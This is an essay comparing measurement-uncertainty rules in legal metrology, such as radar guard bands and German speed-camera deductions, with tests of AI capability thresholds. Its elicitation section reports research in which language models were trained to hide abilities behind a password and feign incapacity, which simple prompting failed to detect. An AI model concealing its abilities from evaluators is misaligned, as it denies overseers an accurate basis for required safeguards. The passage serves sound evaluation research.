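# Measurement uncertainty rules in legal metrology as a model for AI capability thresholds

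## Measured limits in law and in AI: the basic ideas

Legal metrology is the part of law and administration that regulates measurements and measuring instruments. Much of it deals with the problem that laws set exact limits but no instrument is exact. For example, a police radar might show 52 km/h for a car on a street where the limit is 50. The radar can be off by a few km/h in either direction, so the driver may have been doing 54, or 49, which is legal. Whoever decides on the fine has only the displayed number and must judge whether it is enough to justify one.

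AI developers and legislators have run into the same difficulty. They attach duties to what an AI model can do, which they determine through tests whose results are also inexact. Regulators of speed, breath alcohol and exhaust gas have dealt with uncertain results for decades, so their rules are an obvious place to look for a template.

### Error and uncertainty

Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, call the quantity that someone sets out to measure the measurand. In the radar case, the measurand is the speed of the car as it passed, which the officer can only infer from the 52 on the display. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes, gives the example of a steel block. Nobody can observe the block's length directly, so one infers it from the reading of a micrometer closed on its two ends.

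The legal limit is the value of the measurand at which the law's consequence begins, here an actual speed of 50 km/h. Traffic law forbids driving faster than that, whatever a radar shows. Doubtful measurements are a problem because the radar reading can differ from the actual speed.

Error is the measured value minus the true value. If a roadside device reads 52 km/h, the error is +3 km/h if the car was doing 49 and −2 km/h if it was doing 54. The standard dictionary of metrology, published by a joint committee of eight international organisations (JCGM, 2012), treats the true value as unknowable in practice, so the error of a single roadside reading is also unknowable in practice.

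Repeating a measurement affects random and systematic errors differently. Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. If the officer could take four readings of the same car at the same steady speed, and the random errors were independent, their average would scatter half as much as a single reading, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Systematic error stays constant or changes in a predictable way. If a badly adjusted radar adds 3 km/h to every reading, the average of a thousand readings will still include that 3 km/h error, and the officer could not detect it from the readings alone.

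A technician finds a systematic error by comparing the radar with a measurement standard, a reference whose value is known far more accurately than the radar can measure it. Subtracting the standard's value from the radar's reading gives an estimate of the error, which users can then correct for. Legal testing uses the same subtraction but usually skips the correction. Instead, the law sets a maximum permissible error, the largest error an approved instrument may show, and an instrument that exceeds it fails.

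Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that could reasonably be the true one, given the result. OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) describes it as a measure of how well people believe they know the true value, and the word "believe" is deliberate. Until the 1990s, metrologists typically reported a best estimate and, separately, the known systematic and random errors. A 1993 international guide treated both kinds of error the same way and combined them in one figure. The standard deviation of the resulting spread is the standard uncertainty, written u.

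Suppose u is 2 km/h for the radar, the spread follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the officer knew nothing about the car's speed beforehand. With y for the reading and L for the legal limit, the probability that the car was over the limit is

P = Φ((y − L) / u) = Φ((52 − 50) / 2) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. That leaves a 16% chance that the driver did nothing wrong. Error and uncertainty need not go together. A crude radar with a large u may by luck be exactly right about one car. A radar with a small stated u may be badly wrong, if whoever worked out the figure overlooked a systematic error. A stated uncertainty covers only the causes of error that somebody thought of.

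The officer can be wrong in two ways. A false positive treats something under the limit as over it, as when the officer fines the driver who was doing 49. A false negative does the reverse, as when the officer waves through a driver who was doing 54 because the radar showed 50. (The metrology literature often reverses these labels, because there a "positive" result means that an item has passed.) The officer can reduce the risk of false positives by acting only on readings some way above 50, which leaves a gap that metrologists call a guard band, but this raises the risk of false negatives. Statistics cannot determine which risk matters more, so the 2012 OIML guide leaves the choice of limits to policy, as it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

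### What legal metrology is for

A petrol station is a simple example of why measurement needs its own branch of law. Small errors in either direction tend to average out over many purchases, as OIML's *What is legal metrology?* points out, but biased errors do not, and they can cost one side a great deal. Customers also can't check the pump themselves. *Elements for deciding the appropriate level of confidence in regulated measurements* (2006), from WELMEC, the cooperation body of Europe's legal metrology services, explains that legislatures set accuracy requirements because most people lack the knowledge, opportunity or equipment to verify the measurements they depend on. The same need arises wherever an authority uses a measurement to impose a sanction. National authorities therefore write requirements for instruments, test both designs and individual devices, inspect instruments in use,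 and maintain the chain of comparisons that links each instrument to a national standard.

OIML, a treaty organisation founded in 1955 with 129 members by its own count, coordinates this work internationally. It mainly produces model regulations called Recommendations, which it says member states are morally obliged to implement as far as possible. World trade law gives these some added weight, because parties to the agreement on technical barriers to trade must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. States have based national law on Recommendations for speed radar and evidential breath analysers (World Metrology Day, 2012), and Patoray (2017) mentions another for instruments that measure vehicle exhaust.

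How much error the law allows depends on the consequences of the result. WELMEC's paper includes a worked example on petrol pumps in which 4% of the meters were outside their permitted error of 0.5%, though within 1%, and inspectors did not have to take any of them out of use. WELMEC is much stricter about traffic control and alcohol testing, where it says courts should accept a faulty measurement only if the fault favours the accused. This is because a wrong reading there can lead to a heavy fine or prison.

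### Capability thresholds and capability tests

A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a legal duty or a company safeguard begins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes capability thresholds as the most common type in companies' safety frameworks in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. Speed limits are similar, since legislators care about crashes but regulate speed because it is easier to measure. Developers name in advance, in their frameworks, the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The brief's example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

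Most company policies describe such levels in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, describes the policies of xAI and Magic as unusual for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. However, a hypothetical numerical example is easier to follow.

Suppose a law requires strict security measures for any model that can complete at least half of a certain class of computer break-ins, and a developer has built a model called Heron. A testing firm assembles 200 tasks of this class. Each is a program with a planted flaw, running in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. Heron receives a description of the task, and software called a scaffold passes its commands to the computer and returns the output. When Heron stops, a script checks whether it obtained a secret file. A language model's output is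 partly random, so Heron may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. The firm therefore runs every task five times. Of the 1,000 attempts, 470 succeed, which gives Heron a score of 47%, below the 50% threshold.

Part of the doubt about this score is random error. Five attempts per task already average out some of the luck in single attempts, and fifty would average out more. But more attempts don't reduce the luck in the choice of tasks, because another 200 from the same class might have been a little easier. How much this matters depends on what the 47% is meant to measure. In a February 2026 statistical report, NIST, the US national measurement institute, worked on estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning how well a model would do on the wider class of questions that a benchmark represents. That can differ from its accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and ExecutiveGov,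 a trade publication, reported NIST's advice that the two need different calculations.

The law on break-ins applies to the wider class. Suppose the firm calculates a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points for Heron's success rate on that class. Heron is then one standard uncertainty below the threshold, and the formula used for the driver gives a 16% chance that its true success rate is 50% or higher. Up to this point, a model can be treated the same way as a car.

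### Elicitation

A second team tests Heron on the same 200 tasks, but lets the model keep notes, gives it ten times the computing budget and rewrites the instructions. Heron scores 58%. A third team trains Heron further on a few hundred solved break-ins, which is called fine-tuning, and gets 66%.

The teams varied elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that a tester uses to bring out a model's ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure for putting an upper bound on how well a model might do at a task once it is in use. The essay distinguishes two worries behind this. The first is that a hostile user might improve the model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a better scaffold. The second is that some input nobody tried in testing might trigger dangerous behaviour without anyone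 intending it.

The choice of elicitation technique can decide the result of a capability test. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the most resistant models. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models lacked it. Because the models were trained to hide their abilities, the experiment does not show how often ordinary models do anything similar. However, an earlier version of the paper notes that people have also drawn unsuspected abilities out of ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

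The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability that greater effort would bring out. In the first team's test of Heron, the gap is at least 19 points, more than six times the standard uncertainty. It also behaves like a systematic error, because repetition does not remove it. If the first team ran its test a thousand times, its estimate would become more precise but stay near 47%.

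Whether the gap is an error depends on the measurand. If the law means Heron's success rate under the first team's exact procedure, 47% is a good measurement and the later scores are irrelevant. If it means the highest success rate anyone could get from Heron, 47% is far too low, and 66% may be too low as well. JCGM recognizes the general problem that when a quantity's definition leaves details open, a set of true values is consistent with it. That set is negligibly narrow for a car's speed, but for "can complete half of these break-ins" it could easily run from below the threshold to well above it.

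Which mistake matters more also differs between traffic law and AI. Traffic courts worry most about punishing an innocent driver. In AI, a false positive puts costly security around a model that did not need it, while a false negative releases, without the protection the law meant to require, a model that can do the break-ins. The false negative looks worse, at least where the feared harm is large. A rule that gives the benefit of the doubt to the party being tested may therefore be right for the driver but wrong for Heron's developer.

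These problems strain the assumptions behind the metrologists' methods, though they don't make the comparison hopeless. The 2012 OIML guide is meant for a single quantity, defined precisely enough to have essentially one true value, and it assumes that testers have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognised. A radar reading can meet those conditions. Heron's score meets them only if the law specifies the elicitation method, and testers do not yet agree on how to specify it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, lists the model's reliability and the design of the scaffold and the sandbox as further complications in tests where a model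 acts through tools over many steps.

The main legal methods for handling uncertain measurements that might also work for AI capabilities are subtracting a fixed amount from the reading, building a margin into the limit itself, and multiplying the limit by a factor.

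## Decision rules for measurements close to a limit

Each of these methods changes the comparison between a reading and a legal limit. Officials compare the reading with a number called the acceptance limit, which may differ from the legal limit. A decision rule, fixed in advance, sets out how to account for uncertainty when declaring a result over or under the limit. Most of the theory is in the two OIML guides already mentioned. The 2012 guide, cited as JCGM 106 after the joint committee that wrote it, works out the mathematics of decision rules. The 2017 guide, cited as G 19, advises people who write regulations, including on when inspectors can do without the mathematics.

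### From a reading to a probability

The 84% probability that the driver with a reading of 52 km/h was speeding depends on two assumptions, which the derivation brings out.

Take a car with true speed v. Assume first that the radar's errors, after correction for known systematic ones, follow a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation u. The probability density of a reading y is then proportional to

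exp(−(y − v)² / 2u²).

This expression gives the chances of different readings for a known speed. The officer has the opposite problem, a known reading and an unknown speed. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

density of v after the reading ∝ density of v before the reading × exp(−(y − v)² / 2u²).

The density before the reading is the prior distribution, which expresses what the officer already knew about the car's speed. The second assumption is that the officer knew so little that the prior is practically flat near the reading. It then drops out, and what remains is a normal curve for v, centred on y, with standard deviation u. The probability that the car was over the legal limit L is the area under that curve above L:

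P(v > L) = 1 − Φ((L − y) / u) = Φ((y − L) / u).

OIML's 2012 guide treats a flat prior as a good approximation when the measurement is accurate and little was known beforehand. It also says that in many assessments nobody considers the prior.

To turn the formula into a decision rule, the rule-maker chooses a probability, finds the z for which Φ(z) equals it, and requires a reading at least z × u beyond the limit. For a limit of 50 and u = 2, this gives the following readings.

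| Required probability | z | Reading that proves excess | Reading that proves compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 51.7 or more | 48.3 or less |
| 90% | 1.28 | 52.6 or more | 47.4 or less |
| 95% | 1.64 | 53.3 or more | 46.7 or less |
| 99% | 2.33 | 54.7 or more | 45.3 or less |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 56.2 or more | 43.8 or less |

### Three rules for a reading of 52

The simplest rule, which metrologists call simple acceptance, is to compare the reading directly with the limit of 50. An officer who follows it treats the driver at 52 as speeding. The rule is also called shared risk, because neither side gets the benefit of the doubt and both bear the risk of a wrong decision. Uncertainty still matters, since the parties usually agree beforehand on how large it may be.

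An officer who must be 95% sure that a driver exceeded the limit acts only on readings of 53.3 or more. The reading of 52 gives 84%, so the officer takes no action. This rule is called guarded rejection, and according to OIML people often use it when they want clear evidence before taking a negative action. The 2012 guide gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit, a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading, and police who want to be 99.9% sure. They should write tickets from 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reading, as German authorities do, is equivalent, since "y − 3.3 is at least 50" means the same as "y is at least 53.3".

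The third rule, guarded acceptance, requires 95% confidence of compliance. Only readings of 46.7 or less count as under the limit, so 52 and 48 both fail, though an officer would let 48 go under either of the other rules. This rule would be absurd for drivers but could be sensible for a poison in drinking water.

The three rules give the same answer except for readings between 46.7 and 53.3 km/h. This band is about 3.3u wide, so a radar with half the uncertainty would have a band half as wide.

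The multipliers in the table apply when u is well known. If a laboratory estimated u from only a few measurements, the guard band has to be wider. In another example from the 2012 guide, a laboratory tests farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally. The threshold is 2.00 µg/L. The laboratory adds a known amount near the threshold to ten clean samples, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. For ten samples the 95% multiplier is 1.83 instead of 1.64, which puts the acceptance limit at 2.37 µg/L. A result above that limit makes the sample suspect but does not establish an offence, so the laboratory follows up with a confirmation procedure.

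### An item exactly at the limit

Suppose a car is doing exactly 50, which is legal. The radar's errors are symmetric, so half of its readings will be above 50, and under simple acceptance the driver has a one-in-two chance of a fine. Even a radar with a tenth of the uncertainty would read above 50 half the time.

Buyers of manufactured parts often approve a supplier only if a "capability index", which measures how comfortably production stays within specification, is at least 1.33. They typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. A larger sample does narrow the range of true values around the threshold for which the chance of approval is close to one half. The width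 of that range shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many parts. By their approximation, even a supplier with a true index of 1.5 would fail about one time in five when the buyer measures 30 parts.

A guard band changes these chances by moving the acceptance limit, A. The officer treats a car as over the limit if its reading is above A. For a car with true speed v, the chance of this is Φ((v − A) / u). The table shows this chance for the three 95% rules.

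| True speed (km/h) | Proof of compliance (A = 46.7) | Simple acceptance (A = 50) | Proof of excess (A = 53.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 36% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 48 | 74% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 52 | 99.6% | 84% | 26% |
| 54 | over 99.9% | 98% | 64% |
| 56 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% |

The guard band moves the speed at which a driver has an even chance of being fined from 50 to 53.3, where any driver who is fined was speeding. However, the officer catches only about a quarter of the drivers who are doing 52, so in practice the limit has gone up. Requiring proof of compliance moves the even chance down to 46.7, where every driver who is fined is innocent.

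### Who bears the uncertainty

The two guarded rules have opposite effects, so engineers need a convention for choosing between them. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), known as ISO 14253-1, provides one for deciding whether a machined part meets its tolerance and whether a measuring instrument keeps within its maximum permissible errors. Under this convention, the uncertainty counts against whichever party is trying to prove conformity or nonconformity. A supplier who wants to show that a part conforms must get a result inside the limit by the width of the guard band, and a customer who wants to return the part must get a result outside the limit by the same margin.

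The edition that OIML's 2012 guide describes sets a default guard band of 2u for proving conformity, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part at or below 2.3%. With an upper limit of 50 and u = 2, the supplier needs a result of 46 or less to prove that a part is good, and a customer with the same guard band needs 54 or more to prove that it is bad. If both measure 52, neither can prove their case.

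This convention gives the party with the burden of proof a reason to measure well. If the supplier buys a better instrument and reduces u from 2 to 1, the acceptance limit rises from 46 to 48 and more good parts pass. The other party benefits from poor measurement. When police must prove excess at 95%, a radar with u = 4 raises the acceptance limit from 53.3 to 56.6, which favors the driver. This does little harm as long as the police choose the radar, but it could do a lot if the party under test also controlled the quality of the measurement, as AI developers do when they test their own models.

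The convention resembles criminal procedure, in which the prosecution has to prove its case. But it only determines what follows once the burden of proof is settled. Legislators must decide whether a factory has to prove that its waste water is clean or an inspector has to prove that it is dirty, and that decision can matter more than any refinement of the statistics.

### How the rule and the assumed distribution change the verdict

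An example from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemistry laboratories, shows how a decision rule chosen before the measurement can determine whether a batch passes. In *Use of uncertainty in compliance* (2021), a batch of steel must contain between 16.0% and 18.0% nickel. The laboratory measures 16.1%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, including the uncertainty from sampling the batch. Under simple acceptance the batch passes. If the rule requires 95% confidence in compliance, a guard band of 0.17 points narrows the acceptance zone to 16.2–17.8%, and the batch fails. The result is one standard uncertainty inside the limit, so the probability that the batch is good is about 84%. A buyer who rejects batches with this result will usually reject good steel, but that may still be the right policy if bad steel is dangerous enough.

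The second example is a banned substance with an upper limit of 2 ng/g. The laboratory wants 95% confidence that a sample is over the limit before it reports a violation, and its standard uncertainty is very large, at 35% of the value. It measures 3.3 ng/g. Whether this is a violation depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal curve, the acceptance limit is about 3.2 ng/g and the sample is in violation. If they follow a lognormal curve, which is stretched towards high values and never goes below zero, the acceptance limit is 3.6 ng/g and the sample is compliant.

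The lognormal curve is probably the better choice. With a relative uncertainty of 35%, errors tend to multiply the true value instead of adding to it, and a normal curve gives some probability to negative concentrations, which are impossible. Both calculations use the uncertainty at the legal limit. It is also defensible to let uncertainty grow with the reading, as in the 100 km/h example, and that formula shifts the limit even further, to 2 / (1 − 0.35 × 1.64), or about 4.7 ng/g. For the radar, with its 2% uncertainty, the same choice moves the acceptance limit by less than half a km/h. The assumed distribution hardly matters when uncertainty is small, but a regulator who specifies only "95% confidence" for a measurement with large uncertainty leaves much of the decision to the laboratory. Eurachem therefore expects laboratories to justify the distribution they assume, as well as to document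 the rule in advance.

### The risk for one item and the average over many

The probabilities so far concern a single item with a known reading. A police chief choosing a rule for a whole city instead needs to know how many drivers officers will wrongly fine over a year. OIML's 2012 guide calls the first risk "specific" and the second "global."

The global risk depends on how fast people drive as well as on the radar. If nobody drives at anywhere near 50, almost no reading will be misleading, however poor the radar. To calculate the risk, one takes the chance of a reading above A at each legal speed and weights it by how common that speed is:

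R = ∫ g(v) · Φ((v − A) / u) dv, over all v up to L.

Here the prior distribution g(v) describes the speeds of cars on the road, and calculating any global risk requires it.

Suppose speeds on a quiet street follow a normal curve with a mean of 45 km/h and a standard deviation of 4. Of 10,000 cars, about 1,060 exceed the 50 km/h limit. With simple acceptance, the police fine about 1,320 drivers, of whom about 510 are innocent, and miss about 250 who were speeding. If they add a guard band and require a reading of 53.3, they fine about 320, of whom about 23 are innocent, but miss about 760 who were speeding.

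The innocent share under the stricter rule is about 7%, although the rule was supposed to guarantee at least 95% certainty in every case. The guarantee fails because it assumes a flat prior, while slow cars are much more common than fast ones on this street. A high reading is therefore more likely than the formula suggests to come from a slow car whose speed was overestimated. With this prior, a car with a reading of 52 has a 63% probability of speeding, compared with 84% under a flat prior. On a faster street, with a mean of 55 and the same spread, the probability is 93%.

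Using the prior would make the probabilities more accurate, but a court might not accept it, because a driver's guilt would then depend partly on how other people drive on that street. Ignoring the prior treats all drivers alike but makes the stated probability wrong for some of them. I see no purely statistical way to choose between the two.

In the 2012 guide's main example, a manufacturer makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and very accurate measurements of a sample show that 10% are not. The manufacturer inspects every resistor with a quicker meter, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and sets a guard band of 0.02 ohms inside each limit. Of 100 resistors, 84 pass, and about one of those is bad. Of the 16 that fail, 7 are good. The manufacturer can compare the cost of rejecting those 7 with the cost of shipping more bad ones and adjust the guard band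 accordingly.

That calculation was possible because the maker could first measure a large sample of similar resistors. A regulator with only a few dissimilar items has no such sample, so any average risk they calculate will mostly reflect the prior they assumed.

### Maximum permissible errors and the implicit route

Inspectors check shop scales and petrol pumps without calculating probabilities on site. An inspector might put a certified 1,000 g weight on a scale, see 1,004 g, compare the 4 g error with a maximum permissible error of 5 g, and pass the scale. According to OIML's 2017 guide, G 19, such a test can still account for uncertainty because officials have dealt with it at two earlier points.

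Authorities first consider measurement uncertainty when they set the maximum permissible error. This limit should protect buyers, but it cannot sensibly be smaller than what a test can detect. If the test's uncertainty cannot be reduced, the permitted error may have to increase. Very tight limits also make instruments more expensive to build, and customers will probably pay the difference. Authorities often allow more error once an instrument is in use. European law doubles the permitted error for ordinary weighing instruments in use, and WELMEC describes the same doubling as traditional for many other instruments, mostly for technical reasons.

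The rules also cap the uncertainty of the test, usually at one third or one fifth of the maximum permissible error. The cap normally applies to the expanded uncertainty, which is 2u. For the scale, a cap of one third of 5 g allows a u of about 0.83 g. A scale with a measured error of 4 g then has a probability of Φ(1 / 0.83), or 88%, of truly being within 5 g. With a cap of one fifth, u is 0.5 g and the probability is 98%. A scale whose true error is exactly 5 g still has a 50% chance of passing, but the cap keeps the range of doubtful errors narrow enough that few scales fall within it.

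The 2012 guide has figures for how much a smaller measurement uncertainty helps on average. They assume simple acceptance and items whose true values have a standard deviation of one sixth of the permitted range, so few are out of tolerance. If the expanded uncertainty is half the permitted error, about 0.1% of all items are out of tolerance but pass, and 1.5% are within tolerance but fail. If it is a tenth of the permitted error, the figures fall to 0.04% and 0.07%, so the main benefit here is that fewer good items fail.

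OIML distinguishes a cap on the uncertainty of the whole test from a cap on the uncertainty of the reference alone, such as the certified weight. The second cap is for fairness. If the reference contributes most of the uncertainty, the verdict depends on the quality of the laboratory instead of the instrument, and a maker's instrument could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

The worked example in G 19 shows that these caps can be ambiguous. A pressure gauge has a maximum permissible error of 600 pascals, and the standard uncertainty of its test is about 105 pascals, nearly all of it from the reference. G 19 treats this as a ratio of one sixth, well below a cap of one third. But it defines the cap using expanded uncertainty, which is about 210 pascals, or 35% of the permitted error, and that is just over the cap. A regulator setting a cap therefore needs to specify whether it applies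 to standard or expanded uncertainty, since they differ by a factor of two. If the regulator instead wanted 95% confidence that a gauge complies, G 19 would have the laboratory pass only gauges with a measured error below about 425 pascals.

Regulators tend to prefer the implicit route when many inspectors must decide quickly outside a laboratory, when test uncertainty is small compared with the permitted error, and when passing a bad instrument would not be disastrous. OIML considers this route adequate for a gauge used in weather forecasting, but recommends protecting the user explicitly if the gauge monitors a nuclear reactor vessel or an aircraft's altitude. It also suggests that guard bands may suit type approval, the official testing of a design before anyone may sell it, while simple acceptance may be enough for later periodic checks. WELMEC recommends simple acceptance for trade if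 the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error, but does not extend this to court cases or health care.

The implicit route requires good records. The organisation must have shown that the uncertainty is small and must be able to produce a credible figure if a result is challenged. Without these records, a later official may add a guard band to a permitted error that already allows for uncertainty, and so count the uncertainty twice.

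Once an instrument has passed, users can also estimate its measurement uncertainty from its maximum permissible error. Without a separate calibration, OIML advises them to treat the true value as equally likely to be anywhere within the permitted error on either side of the reading, which gives a standard uncertainty of the permitted error divided by √3. For example, if a radar with a permitted error of 3 km/h reads 52 km/h where the limit is 50, the true speed is between 49 and 55. Five sixths of that range is above the limit, so the probability of speeding is 83%. Any reading above 53 means the vehicle was speeding, provided that the radar still keeps within its permitted error on the road.

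## Speed cameras: a fixed amount subtracted from the reading

German speed enforcement depends on each device staying within its permitted error on the road. Authorities test every design and every unit against that limit, then subtract the full permitted error from every reading. Courts normally accept the result without examining the device again.

### From the test site to the roadside

The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, examines every new speed camera design. In service, a device may be wrong by at most 3 km/h for readings up to 100 km/h, and by 3% of the reading above that. To check this in real traffic, PTB runs reference installations on a busy country road and on a motorway without a speed limit (PTB, 2016). The new device and the installation measure the same vehicles, usually several thousand, including motorcycles, lorries,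 and cars that are braking, overtaking or driving at an angle to the lane. PTB refuses approval if even one error exceeds the limits.

The errors also have to stay well clear of the limits. The approval requirements in PTB's *Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgeräte* (2014) amount to

(f − |m|) / σ ≥ 5,

where f is the error limit, m is the average difference between the device and the reference, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences.

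PTB gives the results for a typical device over 5,136 passes on a road with a limit of 70 km/h. The standard deviation was 0.30 km/h, and the average difference was −0.5 km/h because the device drops the decimals. The error limit of 3 km/h was therefore (3 − 0.5) / 0.30, or 8.3, standard deviations from the average. From this, PTB calculates a chance of about 1 in 8 million billion that an error would reach the limit.

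PTB presents that figure as the chance of an error that harms the driver, but 8.3 standard deviations is the distance to the lower limit, where the device reads too low. The upper limit is 11.7 standard deviations away, so drivers are even safer than PTB suggests. However, the calculation assumes that errors follow a normal curve far beyond the range observed in the test. Without that assumption, 5,136 passes with no violation show, at 95% confidence, only that violations are rarer than about 1 in 1,700 passes, and only for traffic like that at the test site. This is still good evidence, but unusual situations matter more than the normal curve implies.

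The devices discard the measurement in many of these situations. Typical reasons are that one vehicle hides another, a driver brakes hard or changes lane, or someone uses a laser jammer. According to PTB's *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* (2023), even if a device discarded 99% of passes in a session, that would be no reason to doubt the remaining 1%. The error limits therefore only have to hold for the readings the device keeps.

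After approval, verification offices test individual units regularly, about once a year for a fixed camera. Each design must have an input through which the tester can feed standard signals. The device also runs a self-test when switched on, and it must block further measurements if it detects any fault.

The 3 km/h limit dates from the start of German traffic radar. PTB's *60 Jahre „Blitzer“ in Deutschland* (2019) recounts the approval of the first model, the VRG 2, in December 1958. In tests against a reference, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 km/h and ranged from −2.3 to +2.7 km/h. Even if its average error had been zero, the 3 km/h limit would have been only 3.75 standard deviations away, so the device would fail the five-standard-deviation rule. Devices have since become much more accurate but the limit has stayed the same, so the deduction now exceeds the typical error by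 much more than it did then.

### Two readings and a rounding rule

A case that reached the Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1997), shows the calculation for a reading below 100 km/h. A police officer in Jülich aimed a laser gun at a car 201 metres away, on a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the display showed 59 km/h. The authorities did not have to estimate the uncertainty of this particular measurement. They subtracted a fixed 3 km/h and charged the driver with doing 56 km/h, which was 26 over the limit.

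German fines rise in steps with the excess speed, so the deduction acts as a guard band at every step of the scale as well as at the limit. The way the deduction is rounded can therefore change the fine. Suppose a camera reads 135 km/h on a country road with a limit of 80. Three per cent of 135 is 4.05. If the authority rounded this to 4, the driver would be 51 km/h over, which is where a higher fine begins. The authority must round it up to 5, which puts the driver 50 over, in the lower bracket.

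The rule comes from BayObLG's *Prozessuale Tat bei Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung* (2025), a decision of the Bavarian Supreme Court on 3 February 2025. Police had followed a driver on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h and filmed the car with a system that measured 158 km/h. The deduction for this method is 5%, or 7.9 km/h. The trial court thought only 7 km/h should be deducted, but the Supreme Court deducted 8. That left an excess of 50 km/h and a fine of €320, whereas the trial court had found an excess of 55 km/h and imposed €480. The one-month driving ban stayed in place.

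The Supreme Court reasoned that the schedule of fines uses only whole numbers, and that a driver with a calculated excess of 50.1 km/h has not reached 51. Rounding the deduction down would also have given the driver only 4.4%, although the full 5% is meant to cover all the technical uncertainty. The deduction is therefore always rounded up to the next whole km/h, in the driver's favour, even where ordinary rounding would round it down. Oddly, camera readings of 100 and 101 km/h both lead to a charge of 97, because 3% of 101 is slightly more than 3 and is rounded up to 4.

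The trial court's figure of 55 came from an expert, who had calculated for this case that the driver was doing at least 155. The Supreme Court rejected the figure because the judgment did not explain how the expert had reached it. A court that replaces the standard deduction with its own estimate, even a more accurate one, has to give reasons that an appeal court can check.

### The standardised measuring procedure

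Before 1993, several German appeal courts expected trial judges to record in speeding judgments that the device was approved and validly verified, and that the police had followed the manual and run the required function tests. BGH (1993) ended this practice in a decision of 19 August 1993 (4 StR 627/92). The judgment must state the measuring method and the amount subtracted, but does not have to name the model of the device. If the driver makes a full and credible confession, the judge can also omit the method and the amount subtracted.

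The court insisted that the method be stated because some methods are much more reliable than others. German police have used everything from estimates by eye and the speedometer of a following car to light barriers and lasers. An appeal court that knows only the final speed cannot tell whether the trial judge allowed enough for error.

It required no more than this because approval and the deduction are meant to save authorities and judges from needing an expert report in every ordinary case. Speeding cases are numerous and carry administrative penalties. Naming the device would not help an appeal court much, because a real check would require a record of the whole measurement and usually an expert to assess it.

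The court acknowledged that general experience does not show that the devices are always right. Trial judges must therefore allow for possible errors through the deduction and investigate further if there are concrete signs that a measurement went wrong. Drivers can point out such signs and ask the court to take evidence. The deduction accounts for ordinary, known error in the driver's favour, but the driver bears the risk of an unknown defect unless something brings it to light. This division still applies, and BayObLG (2025) repeated on 12 June that a judgment must state the method and the deduction.

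The 1997 decision defined a "standardised" procedure as one whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same results. The procedure need not be fully automatic. An appeal court in Frankfurt had wanted judges to rule out interference from neighbouring vehicles whenever police used a laser gun, because the gun took no photograph. The Federal Court did not think this necessary in every case, though it accepted that heavy traffic or poor visibility might require closer examination.

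Taken literally, this definition describes only repeatability, so a radar that always adds 10 km/h would satisfy it. Verification and PTB's comparison with a reference provide the assurance that the results are also correct, which a uniform procedure alone would not give.

### Access to the data behind the number

Drivers who want a court to examine a speed reading more closely need a concrete sign of an error, but the authority has the device and its data. Some devices do not store the raw data (the signals or intermediate values from which they calculate the speed). A driver who receives only a photograph and a number can hardly show that the number is wrong.

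A driver in Saarland made this argument about the Traffistar S 350. The defence asked for expert evidence that nobody could check the device's measurements afterwards, and argued that the procedure should therefore no longer count as standardised. The trial court refused, but Saarland's constitutional court sided with the driver in July 2019. Courts elsewhere mostly disagreed. A lower court in North Rhine-Westphalia called the Saarland requirements excessive, and in 2025 that state's constitutional court dismissed a complaint by the driver in that case as inadmissible.

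On 12 November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court left the standardised procedure in place but held that a fair trial can require the authority to give a driver information about the measurement that is not in the case file (2 BvR 1616/18). *Scope of the right of access to the files* (Fromm, 2021) describes the case, in which a driver accused of exceeding a 120 km/h limit by 30 km/h had asked for such information. With it, drivers can search for the concrete signs of error that the procedure expects them to present. A Bavarian decision that followed the ruling, *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2021), applied it to the raw data of the driver's own measurement. The Verfassungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg overturned the decisions against another driver, who had asked for device data without success.

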